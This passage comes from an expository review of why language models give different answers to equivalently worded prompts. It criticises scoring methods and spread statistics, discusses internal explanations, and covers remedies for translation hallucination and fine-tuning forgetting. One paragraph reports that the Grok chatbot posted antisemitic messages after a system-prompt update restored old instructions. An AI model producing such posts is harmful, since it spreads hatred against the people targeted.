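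The overall results are less alarming than that example. The share of valid responses was 98% to 99% with the original questions, about 96% with replaced terms and 93% to 95% with rearranged sentences. The decline with rearranged sentences was about 5 points, although the abstract describes the models as often breaking down.

Even the 5 points are uncertain. The test used 100 questions, yet the shares have two decimal places, which 100 yes-or-no results can't produce, so it is unclear what they average. Two of the five models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are built to read text, not write it, and the others include GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are old. Some edits may also have changed the meaning. One replaced "auscultation", listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. The study is a reasonable warning against trusting a single phrasing of a clinical question, but its numbers are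 too weak to show how large the danger is.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A model may give the right answer under every prompt but word it differently, and a scoring program that accepts only one wording will mark some of the replies wrong. For example, if the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a word-matching score gives it half credit.

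Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem that is harder to see. The usual scoring program counts the most probable of the permitted answers as the model's choice, without reading a written reply. In one of their prompts, Hua and colleagues instruct the model to reply "I have chosen option" and then the letter. A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probability of a bare letter at that point may have little to do with the answer it would have given.

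To test this, they wrote 12 prompts for each benchmark and gave them to seven chat models. They scored the replies with the usual rigid method, then again using a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the full reply, and labels whether the reply matches the answer.

With rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so under the worst prompt the model's probabilities predicted the answer no better than chance, even though about 90% of its written replies were right.

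The rankings of the models also became steadier across prompts. Hua and colleagues measured this by averaging a rank correlation over all pairs of prompts. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order under both prompts and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the last column of the table, three students judged the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 prompts.

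| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | n/a | 0.81 | 88% |

The scoring program for MATH, a set of competition problems, simplifies mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, so it can recognise a right answer in many forms. It produces stable rankings without a judge, as we would expect if rigid matching causes the instability.

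The artefact also appears in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised the average accuracy from 37% to 56%. This matters because Sclar and colleagues took many of their largest spreads from the same model family.

The students' verdicts agreed closely with Gemini's on most benchmarks, which suggests that Gemini was not hiding real differences by judging too leniently. Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, and the students also agreed less with one another there. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed little on ARC-Challenge, except that the standard deviation for Gemini's own answers fell from 2.0 points to 0.5.

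### Does the objection reach the other studies?

Hua and colleagues' criticism of rigid scoring also applies to Sclar and colleagues, who scored answers by comparing probabilities or by checking whether the reply began with the exact expected text. In their results, changing one feature of a format, such as a space, moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases with exact matching but in only 11% with probabilities. Removing a colon even raised accuracy under one scoring method and lowered it under the other. The 76-point spread is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much worse a user's answers would get. However, Hua and colleagues did not re-score those experiments, and their own multiple-choice prompts contained no worked examples. Examples show a model what form of answer to use, so rigid scoring may distort results less when prompts include them.

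The same objection applies to Su and colleagues, who scored the open models by probability. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 8B averaged 30% accuracy across the separators, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This looks more like Gemma's failure under rigid scoring than an inability to answer everyday questions.

GPT-4o doesn't reveal the necessary probabilities, so a program written for the study searched its replies for an answer letter, because the standard program had misread them. When a question mark separated the examples, GPT-4o scored 33%, more than four standard deviations below its average. The question mark may have made the model answer less accurately, or it may have changed the form of the replies so that the new program missed the answers too. Reading a few dozen replies would show which happened.

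Sadrieh makes the opposite complaint, that scoring by probability can hide sensitivity to the prompt. The right option may stay slightly more probable than the others under every prompt while the text the model would actually write changes a lot. Both complaints can be correct, since one concerns prompts that make all the permitted answers improbable and the other concerns prompts that leave their ranking unchanged. Both are reasons to let the model write its answer and then judge what it wrote.

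Sadrieh fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models in several ways and tested them on 11 tasks. The average gap between the best and worst prompt was 29 points for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 22 points for the one with 8 billion. He mostly scored written answers with ROUGE-L, which Hua and colleagues could also criticise as too rigid. However, he reports that the models answered in the right format in all the outputs he inspected by hand. If that holds in general, the differences come mainly from the answers themselves, and more tolerant scoring would not remove them.

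Some formatting failures are real problems rather than artefacts of the scoring. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the model had to return its result under the heading "answer", but after the prompt's vocabulary changed, it used "My answer is" instead. The diagnosis was still right, so a judge would accept it, but a hospital program looking for the "answer" heading would find nothing. The judge's score is the relevant one for a person reading the output in a chat window, while a developer who passes the output to other software also needs the strict score.

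### Stable averages, unstable answers

Hua and colleagues' conclusion that prompts have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct is stronger than the students' verdicts support. By those verdicts, 27% of the questions across all six benchmarks were answered correctly under at least one of the 12 prompts and incorrectly under at least one other. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was almost half.

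The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. On MATH, the worked examples changed along with the wording, so some of the instability may come from the examples.

Changing the prompt can change which questions a model answers correctly with little effect on its average accuracy, because the gains and losses roughly cancel out. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across prompts, yet for 14% of the sampled questions, the prompt determined whether its answer was marked correct. A researcher comparing models can ignore these changes, but they matter to a user who needs the right answer to one question.

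Sadrieh measures the cancellation by comparing two gaps. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst prompt for a whole dataset. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst prompt for each example separately, averaged over the examples. The share of the sensitivity that the global gap misses is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{\text{global gap}}{\text{local gap}}$$

Suppose prompt A is right on the first 80 of 100 examples and prompt B on the last 80. Both are 80% accurate, so the global gap is zero. But on 40 examples only one of the two prompts is right, so the local gap is 40 points and ρ is 1. If the same prompt were right on every example where the two differ, ρ would be 0.

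In Sadrieh's experiments, ρ averaged 54%. It was above 70% on two tasks about inference and word meaning, but only 15% on HellaSwag, a task about completing descriptions, where a few prompts were bad for nearly every example. Some of this difference may come from the number of prompts, which was five for HellaSwag and 15 for the inference task. The local gap tends to grow with more prompts because each example has more chances to go right or wrong. Still, the result agrees with the students' verdicts that the prompt that is best on average is often wrong for a particular input. Choosing a good prompt once therefore does not make the output dependable.

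### Why a spread needs care

The spread is easy to understand, but it depends on how many prompts the researchers tried. The best of 100 scores will usually be higher than the best of ten, and the worst will be lower, even if all the prompts are equally good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation σ and follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of *n* prompts is

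$$E[\text{spread}]=d_n\,\sigma$$

where *d*ₙ is a known constant for each *n*. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected gaps are as follows.

| Number of prompts | *d*ₙ | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 9.2 points |
| 30 | 4.09 | 12.3 points |
| 100 | 5.02 | 15.0 points |

A headline such as "accuracy varies by 15 points depending on the prompt" could therefore describe 100 prompts that don't differ at all.

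Prompts' scores can differ by chance. A model that samples its output can score differently when it repeats the same test. Even without sampling, scores depend on which examples are in the test set. Suppose two prompts are equally good in general, but on 20% of examples only one of them leads to a correct answer, and each does so equally often. With 250 test examples, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(0.2/250), or about 2.8 points. For 100 such prompts, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 10 points.

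The formula also helps with comparing published figures and spotting misprints. Sclar and colleagues' median spread of 7.5 points for ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4. With 320 formats, the same standard deviation would give a spread of about 14 points, so most of the gap between 7.5 and the 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B could come from testing more formats. Hua and colleagues state that Gemma's accuracy under the judge varied by 17 points, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't be more than about 2.4 points apart, so they probably meant 1.7.

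Chance still can't explain the large effects. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation well below 1 point, but Su and colleagues measured 4 to 9 points. The separators changed the scores, whether or not they changed the quality of the answers.

Choosing the best and worst prompt separately for each request inflates the gap even more. Cao and colleagues measured sensitivity this way, according to Alkaeed, so a different rewording can be the worst one for each request. Suppose that wording has no effect and a model's reply beats a rival's 30% of the time by luck. With ten rewordings per request, the best reply would win for about 97% of requests and the worst for almost none, a gap of about 97 points. The 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B-chat needs to be compared with the gap that appears when the same model answers the same prompt ten times.

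Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers report the range of scores over plausible formats instead of a single score. That is an improvement, but a report should also state how many prompts it used and how it chose them. The mean and standard deviation are better summaries than the two extremes, which tend to move further apart as more prompts are tested. For the bad cases, the score that 90% of prompts exceed is more stable than the score of the worst prompt.

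Researchers can separate the effect of the prompt from chance by repeating some prompts unchanged. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts and 2.4 across repetitions of one prompt, the prompts account for a standard deviation of √(3² − 2.4²), or about 1.8 points. A report should also give the share of examples that switch between correct and incorrect, and say whether a program or a judge decided which answers were correct. Companies rarely publish these details. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, note that the documents announcing popular models often contain no analysis of prompt sensitivity.

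### Longer texts and newer models

Nearly all these measurements concern short answers. Someone who generates weather reports or summaries needs to know whether the wording of a prompt changes the facts in the text, its length or what it leaves out. A longer text can change in all these ways without becoming right or wrong as a whole, and it costs more to judge. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested only three versions of each prompt on two benchmarks of open-ended replies because of the price of OpenAI's service.

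Rigid answer matching can't explain the gap that Cao and colleagues report, because their benchmark extends AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges free-form replies. However, choosing the highest and lowest scores separately for each request may explain much of the gap.

Wahle's dissertation, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), reprints earlier experiments on 120 tasks in which models trained on specific types of paraphrase rewrote the instructions. The rewriting improved results by an average of 6.4% in writing titles, 6.3% in summarising and 6.0% in completing texts. These gains are far smaller than the spreads in the multiple-choice studies, but those spreads are between the best and worst prompts, not between rewritten and ordinary ones. The gains also don't show whether the texts became more accurate or only closer to the reference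 texts.

Otmakhova and colleagues' experiments suggest that, in writing tasks with checkable instructions, harmless additions to the prompt such as polite words are a nuisance for developers but don't cause the collapse that Reiter saw in fine-tuned generators. Their tests can detect a missing bullet point but not a wrong wind speed, so they don't show whether these additions affect factual accuracy.

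There is even less evidence on reasoning models. In the same experiments, GPT-5 was steadier than the ordinary chat models on one classification task and less steady on another. The newest model Hua and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from April 2025, and several generations of models have followed it, so we can't tell from their results whether the strongest current models still change their answers to a quarter of the questions.

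In commercial products, the user's words are only part of the prompt. The provider usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, in front of them. The user can therefore get different output from the same words when the provider changes these instructions. Su and colleagues concentrated on open models partly because services such as OpenAI's process prompts in undisclosed ways and may send them to different models.

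This happened publicly in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. In its apology, xAI blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, not the underlying language model. After testing the instructions, xAI singled out a few lines as responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Those lines changed what the prompt asked for, so this case differs from swapping a colon or a synonym. But the instruction was about tone, and it changed the content of the posts far more than a reader would expect from its wording.

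## Why do prompts with the same meaning get different answers?

A network computes with every token in the prompt, so even a stray colon or a typing error that a reader would skip over slightly changes the numbers inside it. Most of these changes have no visible effect because one candidate for the next token is much more probable than the rest. The output can change when two candidates are almost equally probable.

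### From a small shift to a different text

At each step the network gives every token a score, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If tokens A and B have scores *s*_A and *s*_B, the chance of A against B is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

With scores of 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, A has a 55% chance. If a new wording lowers A's score by 0.3 relative to B's, A's chance falls to 47.5% and greedy decoding picks B. If the scores had been 5.0 and 1.8, the same shift would have lowered A's chance from 96% to 95%, and greedy decoding would still have picked A.

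After the switch the two texts diverge, since every later token depends on the one that changed. A long text has many places where this can happen. If it contains five near ties and a rewording has a 20% chance of flipping each, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Many flips are harmless. A weather report, for example, can begin with "Rain" or "Showers" and be correct either way. But a flip can change the whole answer in a multiple-choice test, where the answer may be a single token.

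Some tests hide this divergence. Sadrieh points out that when researchers feed a model the correct preceding tokens at every step, they stop its earlier errors from affecting later predictions. Two prompts can then appear to have almost the same effect even though the model would write quite different texts by itself.

### How far a new wording can move the probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain where the shift in scores comes from. A network turns the prompt into a hidden state, a vector that it updates layer by layer and finally uses to predict the next token. They treat the network as a smooth function of this vector and approximate it near one prompt by a straight line, which is a first-order Taylor expansion:

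$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)=\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}\Delta h+O(\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2)$$

Here *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the hidden states for two wordings of a prompt, Δ*h* is the difference between them, and π(*y* | *h*) is the probability of the next token *y*. The gradient ∇ lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. The last term is the error of the approximation, which shrinks with the square of the distance between the hidden states. If this error is negligible, the change can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the length of Δ*h*:

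$$|\Delta\log\pi|\le\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

The effect of a rewording on the log probability depends as much on the direction it moves the hidden state as on the length of the move. For example, suppose the hidden state has just two numbers and the gradient of the log probability is (0.3, −0.1). If the new wording moves the hidden state by (3, −1), the log probability rises by 1.0, the maximum for a move of that length. If it moves the hidden state by (1, 3), an equally long move, the log probability doesn't change.

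Liu and Chu measured the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts and the size of the gradient in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this, so the upper limit on the change in output rose. By contrast, in an image classifier they trained, the hidden states of pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

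The measurements don't fully support this. A high limit allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, as the move by (1, 3) shows. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because its vectors were scaled to length 1 and so can never be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Making two vectors 35 times longer, while keeping the angle between them the same, increases the distance between them from 2 to 70 even though they are just as similar in direction.

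The straight-line approximation also becomes inaccurate when the hidden states are far apart. In the example of two tokens with scores of 2.0 and 1.8, if we treat A's lead over B as the hidden state, the gradient of A's log probability is 0.45. For a shift of −0.3, the approximation gives a change of −0.135, close to the true −0.146. For a shift of −3, it gives −1.35, but the true change is −2.26, well beyond the supposed limit. Liu and Chu justify the approximation by assuming that prompts with the same meaning have nearby hidden states, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the distance keeps growing. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and that they considered only a single next token.

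They also tested the hidden state's role directly. At one layer, they replaced a prompt's hidden state with that of the reworded prompt, then let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer to science questions originally differed by 2.49 on average between wordings, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of 2. The difference fell in every model tested. This confirms that the wording affects the answer through the hidden state, but a replacement so close to the output was almost certain to reduce the difference. The experiment doesn't show why the hidden states differ.

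A large difference in probability does not always mean a different answer, either. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop right after the last option, where a line break may be more likely to come next than a letter. All the answer letters can then become less probable while their ranking stays the same. Hua and colleagues found the same problem in rigid scoring. This drop in probability may also help explain why, in most of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the answer token's score than the question did.

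### Wording and meaning inside the model

A model's hidden states represent more than a prompt's meaning, so a typing error can change them even when the meaning stays the same. In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typing errors changed hidden states more than changes to spacing and punctuation did, and synonyms changed them least. A typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, whereas replacing one word with another leaves the rest of the tokens unchanged.

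The distance between prompts with the same meaning is easier to interpret when compared with the distance between prompts that differ in meaning. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, using small language models that choose actions in text games. In one game, the prompt describes a household scene, a goal, the objects the player has and the possible actions. They wrote this information in four formats: a plain list, a reordered list, a version with web-style tags, and ordinary prose. They then measured the cosine similarity of the models' hidden states, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

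| Model | Different situations, same format | Same situation, different formats |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 0.992 | 0.376 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 0.998 | 0.469 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.995 | 0.552 |

By these measurements, two unrelated situations in the same format were almost identical, and more alike than one situation in two formats. After the models were fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on the plain list alone, changing the format lowered their success rates by about 30% in some cases.

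The models still took the situation into account. After fine-tuning, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of household games in the training format, though their hidden states for different situations still had a similarity above 0.99. The small remaining differences evidently contained enough information to choose the right action. A model can also represent two formats very differently and still act alike in both. Training on all four formats made success in the household game fairly even across them, while the hidden states for the same situation stayed about as far apart as before.

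Training models to represent prompts with the same meaning more similarly has had mixed results. Aissi and colleagues added a training objective for this, and their smallest model succeeded 92% of the time with a fifth, unfamiliar format, compared with 77% after ordinary training on all four formats. Sadrieh tried a similar objective on two small models. Representations of the same example in different phrasings became much more alike relative to those of other examples, but one model's accuracy hardly changed and the other's fell by 4.4 points. The answers also varied as much as before, or slightly more. Training for similarity didn't raise accuracy even though the two had been correlated across his training methods.

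### The prompt as a clue to the task

Wording may also matter because a model has to work out from the prompt what the user wants. The mixture over tasks that helped explain why fine-tuned models answer the wrong question applies here too. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one task against another after reading a prompt *x* are

$$\frac{P(T_1\mid x)}{P(T_2\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid T_1)}{P(x\mid T_2)}\cdot\frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}$$

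Two prompt layouts that a person may consider equivalent can be different evidence about the task. Suppose a prompt contains a single French word and, before considering the layout, translation and discussion are equally likely to be the task. If the layout is nine times as common in bilingual word lists as in discussions, the model should put the chance of translation at 90%. If it is only 1.5 times as common, the chance is 60%.

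Kim, Choi and colleagues propose a related explanation in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, that a prompt shapes how the model interprets the input and which information it treats as important. In one experiment, three small chat models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences stayed the same, but the prompt was either neutral or drew attention to one of the three relations. The table gives the share of contradictions each model identified.

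| Model | Neutral prompt | Emphasis on contradiction | Emphasis on what follows | Emphasis on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 29% | 45% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81% | 97% | 69% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 45% | 5% | 1% |

The changes go in the direction the prompts suggest, so they aren't random instability. But the prompts don't mean quite the same thing, since each deliberately stresses something different. Kim and colleagues also used only a few handwritten prompts, and they note that it would take several paraphrases of each to separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of particular words. The effects were weaker and less consistent in a harder task that required combining facts from several sentences.

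*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside a model. The researchers compared instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with lists of examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for attention heads whose output, when converted into words, names the task. One head produced "cities" and "towns" for both kinds of prompt, and "companies" when the prompt asked who makes a product. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of these heads for the same task.

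Prompts that led to wrong answers activated the heads more weakly. When asked who produces the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model sometimes gave the film's title, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of the manufacturer, Dodge. Yang and colleagues suggest that the task signal was too weak to overcome a simple association. To test this, they took the heads' average activity from successful prompts, amplified it and inserted it into failing ones, which repaired some of the failures. In a related test on prompts without a task description, activity from a similar but different task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect.

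This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activity changed the answers. It also fits the view that two prompts can specify the same task more or less strongly. However, the repair worked on only some of the failing prompts, and the 17 main tasks were simple, such as giving a capital or an antonym. A model writing a weather report may identify the task correctly and still include different facts depending on the prompt's wording.

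### Why no phrasing is best for every input

A new phrasing can also change how the model combines the words of the question itself. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured this by masking different sets of words and recording the score of the correct answer, *v*. The joint effect of a set of words *S* is what remains after subtracting the effects of all the smaller sets within it:

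$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S')$$

For example, "green hand" means "beginner", which neither word means alone. If the score is 0 with neither word, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 2.0 with both, their joint effect is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7.

When asked which animal does not lay eggs, a model switched its answer from dogs to chickens after "Answers" in the prompt template was changed to "ANSWERS". The joint effect of the words "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the dataset, about half of the important joint effects changed sign when the answer changed. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, so a correct answer under two prompts doesn't mean the model reached it the same way.

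Qin and colleagues found that combinations of many words were the least stable, but the arithmetic may exaggerate this instability. The basic formula for four words adds and subtracts 16 scores, so if each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the result varies with a standard deviation of 0.4. Combinations calculated this way can also reproduce any function exactly, so an exact match with the model's output doesn't prove that the model uses them.

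Sadrieh also found that the effect of a phrasing depends on the question, without examining the model's internals. Dataset averages miss 54% of the gap between the best and worst phrasing for each example, because a phrasing helps on some examples and hurts on others. The Taylor expansion allows for this because the gradient differs between questions, so the same change of wording can point along the gradient for one question and against it for another.

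The 54% doesn't explain why a phrasing suits a particular example. The phrasing may give a useful clue about the task, or it may just flip a near tie by accident. The phrasing that was best on average also often changed with the model. In his two small models, the best phrasing was the same for only about 30% of the datasets. With around six phrasings per dataset, the two models would agree on about 17% by chance alone.

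### Phrasings that pull in different directions during training

Training a model on several phrasings of the same examples may not teach it that the phrasings are equivalent, because they can require opposite changes to the same parameters. Sadrieh calculated a separate gradient for each phrasing at each training step. This gradient gives the change to each parameter that would improve the model's answers for that phrasing. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings required changes in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, where he trained only a small set of added weights, the figure was 63%.

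That figure makes the conflict look more severe than it is, because a parameter counts even if only one phrasing disagrees with the rest. With five phrasings, which is close to his average, random directions would produce a disagreement for 94% of parameters. The gradients as a whole had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, and even the least similar pair had a positive similarity. Averaging them lost about 20% of their length, whereas averaging five unrelated gradients of equal length would lose 55%. The phrasings mostly moved the model in the same direction, but with a good deal of interference.

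The disagreement about how to change the weights was greatest in the early layers. Sadrieh suggests that later layers depend less on the surface form of the prompt. This can be true even though Liu and Chu measured growing distances between hidden states, because those distances don't measure disagreement about how to change the weights.

Finding conflict during training also doesn't prove that the conflict causes sensitivity afterwards. The best evidence that it does comes from a method that resolves the opposing directions before each update. This roughly halved the variation between phrasings in the two small models, but it had no such advantage in the two larger ones, although the conflict in the larger Llama was about as strong. Sadrieh suspects the added weights are the reason, because their updates can't easily be combined one parameter at a time, but he didn't test a version that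 corrects for this.

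## What makes a generator more robust, and what does it cost?

The remedy depends on the failure. A translation model that produces unrelated text about kidney patients has to rely more on its source sentence, while a fine-tuned model has to keep the abilities it had before. A chat model has to give the same answer when a user rewords a question. Most tested remedies help with only one of these problems, and nearly all reduce accuracy or require more computing or effort.

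### Tying a translation to its source

Minimum risk training removed about a fifth of the medical translator's hallucinations. Of the other methods Müller and colleagues tried on the same task, reconstruction reduced hallucinations most. They first trained a single network to translate between German and English in both directions. They then trained it further to translate a German sentence into English and recover the German from its own translation. If the network translates a German sentence about being subtle into an English one about patients with renal impairment, the English contains no clue to the original, so the training penalises it heavily.

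Distillation trains a copy of the translator on the translator's own output instead of human translations. Subword regularisation splits words into tokens differently on each pass through the data, so the network cannot depend on one way of splitting them.

| Training | Hallucinations, other domains | BLEU, other domains | BLEU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 11.7 | 61.5 |
| Reconstruction | 29% | 12.5 | 61.5 |
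| Distillation | 33% | 13.1 | 61.1 |
| Subword regularisation | 37% | 11.2 | 61.4 |

One person judged 400 sentences per system from the other domains, so chance could easily explain a difference of two points. Even the six-point drop for reconstruction is less than twice its standard error (about 3.3 points if the samples are independent). Distillation raised BLEU more than reconstruction did but probably did less to reduce hallucinations, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have picked the wrong method for reducing them.

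Reconstruction needs a second round of training, and it made the translations less fluent. With reconstruction, the translation of the sentence about Turkey's production no longer mentions a hamster, but the country's name appears as "thekei".

Another method, reranking, leaves the network alone and changes how the program chooses its output. The translator produces 50 candidates, and the program picks the one with the highest score:

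$$\text{score}(y)=P(y\mid x)^{a}\cdot P(x\mid y)^{b}\cdot P(y)^{c}$$

The first factor is the ordinary probability of the translation *y* given the source *x*. The second is the probability of getting the source back from the translation, and the third measures how plausible *y* is as English. For the reconstruction model, the best weights were 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08. Suppose a hallucination has log probabilities of −10, −60 and −20 on the three factors, and a correct translation has −12, −15 and −25. The hallucination has the higher ordinary probability, but the log of its combined score is −26.8, compared with −14.0 for the correct translation.

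Together, reconstruction and reranking scored 62.8 BLEU on medical text and 13.0 elsewhere. For German to Romansh, they raised the score on blog posts from 18.9 to 21.6, the best result in the study. The gain outside medicine is small partly because Müller and colleagues had to choose the weights on familiar text. Weights chosen on the new domains would have added another 0.5 to 1 BLEU, but developers can't choose them without knowing the new domain in advance. Reranking also can't help when all 50 candidates are wrong.

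*Progressive Translation* (Wang, Liu and Lam, 2023) had the network write out intermediate steps. For "Das ist sie", it first writes a word-for-word version, "That is she", then puts the words in English order, "That she is", and finally writes "There she is". The idea is that looking up words and reordering them works the same way in every domain, so a network that learns these steps should depend less on the stock phrases of one domain.

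At first this lowered the average score. A network trained on 180,000 sentence pairs from recorded talks and tested on software, law and medicine fell from 13.9 BLEU to 7.9. The likely cause is exposure bias, because in use the network relied on intermediate steps it had written itself, including any mistakes. Training it to write the three sequences in all six possible orders, which was intended to weaken that reliance, raised the score to 16.6.

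The six orders also give six translations of each sentence. A procedure called minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the one most similar on average to all of them:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_i}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(y_i,y_j)$$

Here *u* measures the similarity of two texts. This brought the score to 17.0, while the score on talks fell from 32.1 to 30.5.

Two students judged translations of non-medical text by systems trained on medical data. They found hallucinations in 39% of the ordinary system's translations and 30% of the new system's. The rate was 28% for both a simpler version of the new system, which writes only the word-for-word step, and a rival method that adds artificial training examples. The students often disagreed about fluency, so the small differences between these three methods mean little, and the more elaborate new system has no clear advantage over the other two in reducing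 hallucinations.

The network may have to write up to 18 times as much text, because it produces three sequences in each of six orders. The benefit shrinks as the training set grows. With 200,000 pairs of film subtitles, the full method gained 4.3 BLEU on other domains and did slightly better on subtitles. With 20 million pairs, it gained 0.9 on other domains but lost 1.6 on subtitles. These remedies therefore make most sense for languages with little translated text. For the major languages, a pretrained model will usually help more.

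### Keeping old abilities during fine-tuning

The simplest protection against forgetting is to mix examples of other tasks into the fine-tuning data. If a share *m* of the training examples is general, the training minimises

$$L=(1-m)\,L_{\text{new}}+m\,L_{\text{general}}$$

so a change that helps the new task but ruins summarisation now raises the second term. For 4,000 weather reports and *m* = 0.2, a developer needs 1,000 general examples. The training takes longer, and the added examples protect only abilities that resemble them. Developers of chat models often don't publish their instruction data, so an outsider usually has to find a substitute.

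Another option is to restrict how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains only two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so the developer trains only 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. This saves a lot of memory and reduces forgetting, but it also limits what the model can learn. Biderman and colleagues describe this trade-off in the title of their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. An experiment with a close relative of LoRA shows that some forgetting still occurs.

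In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) wanted to teach chat models the news of 2020 from plain articles, without training questions and answers. When they trained the chat version of Llama 3 directly on the articles, updating only a low-rank adapter, it got better at questions about the news but worse at unrelated ones.

Their remedy builds on weight averaging, which needs no training of its own. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the original model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, the averaged model has the weights

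$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1=\theta_0+\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The one parameter, α, sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. At 0 the result is the original model, and at 1 it is the fine-tuned model. At 0.5 every weight is halfway between the two, so a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.70 during fine-tuning becomes 0.60. The averaged model is no larger or slower than the other two, and a developer can try several values of α and test each on both the new task and the old ones.

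However, averaging the weights doesn't average the outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If the original weights are 1 and 3 and the fine-tuned weights are 3 and 1, both networks multiply by 3, but the averaged network has weights of 2 and 2 and multiplies by 4. The method can work because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

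Fleshman and Van Durme start with three sets of weights: the pretrained model, the chat model made from it, and the pretrained model after fine-tuning on the new articles. They add a share of each change to the pretrained weights:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{pre}}+a\,(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})+b\,(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

Setting both *a* and *b* to 0.5 worked well. The pretrained weights then cancel out, leaving the plain average of the chat model and the model that learned the news. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the exact reference answer.

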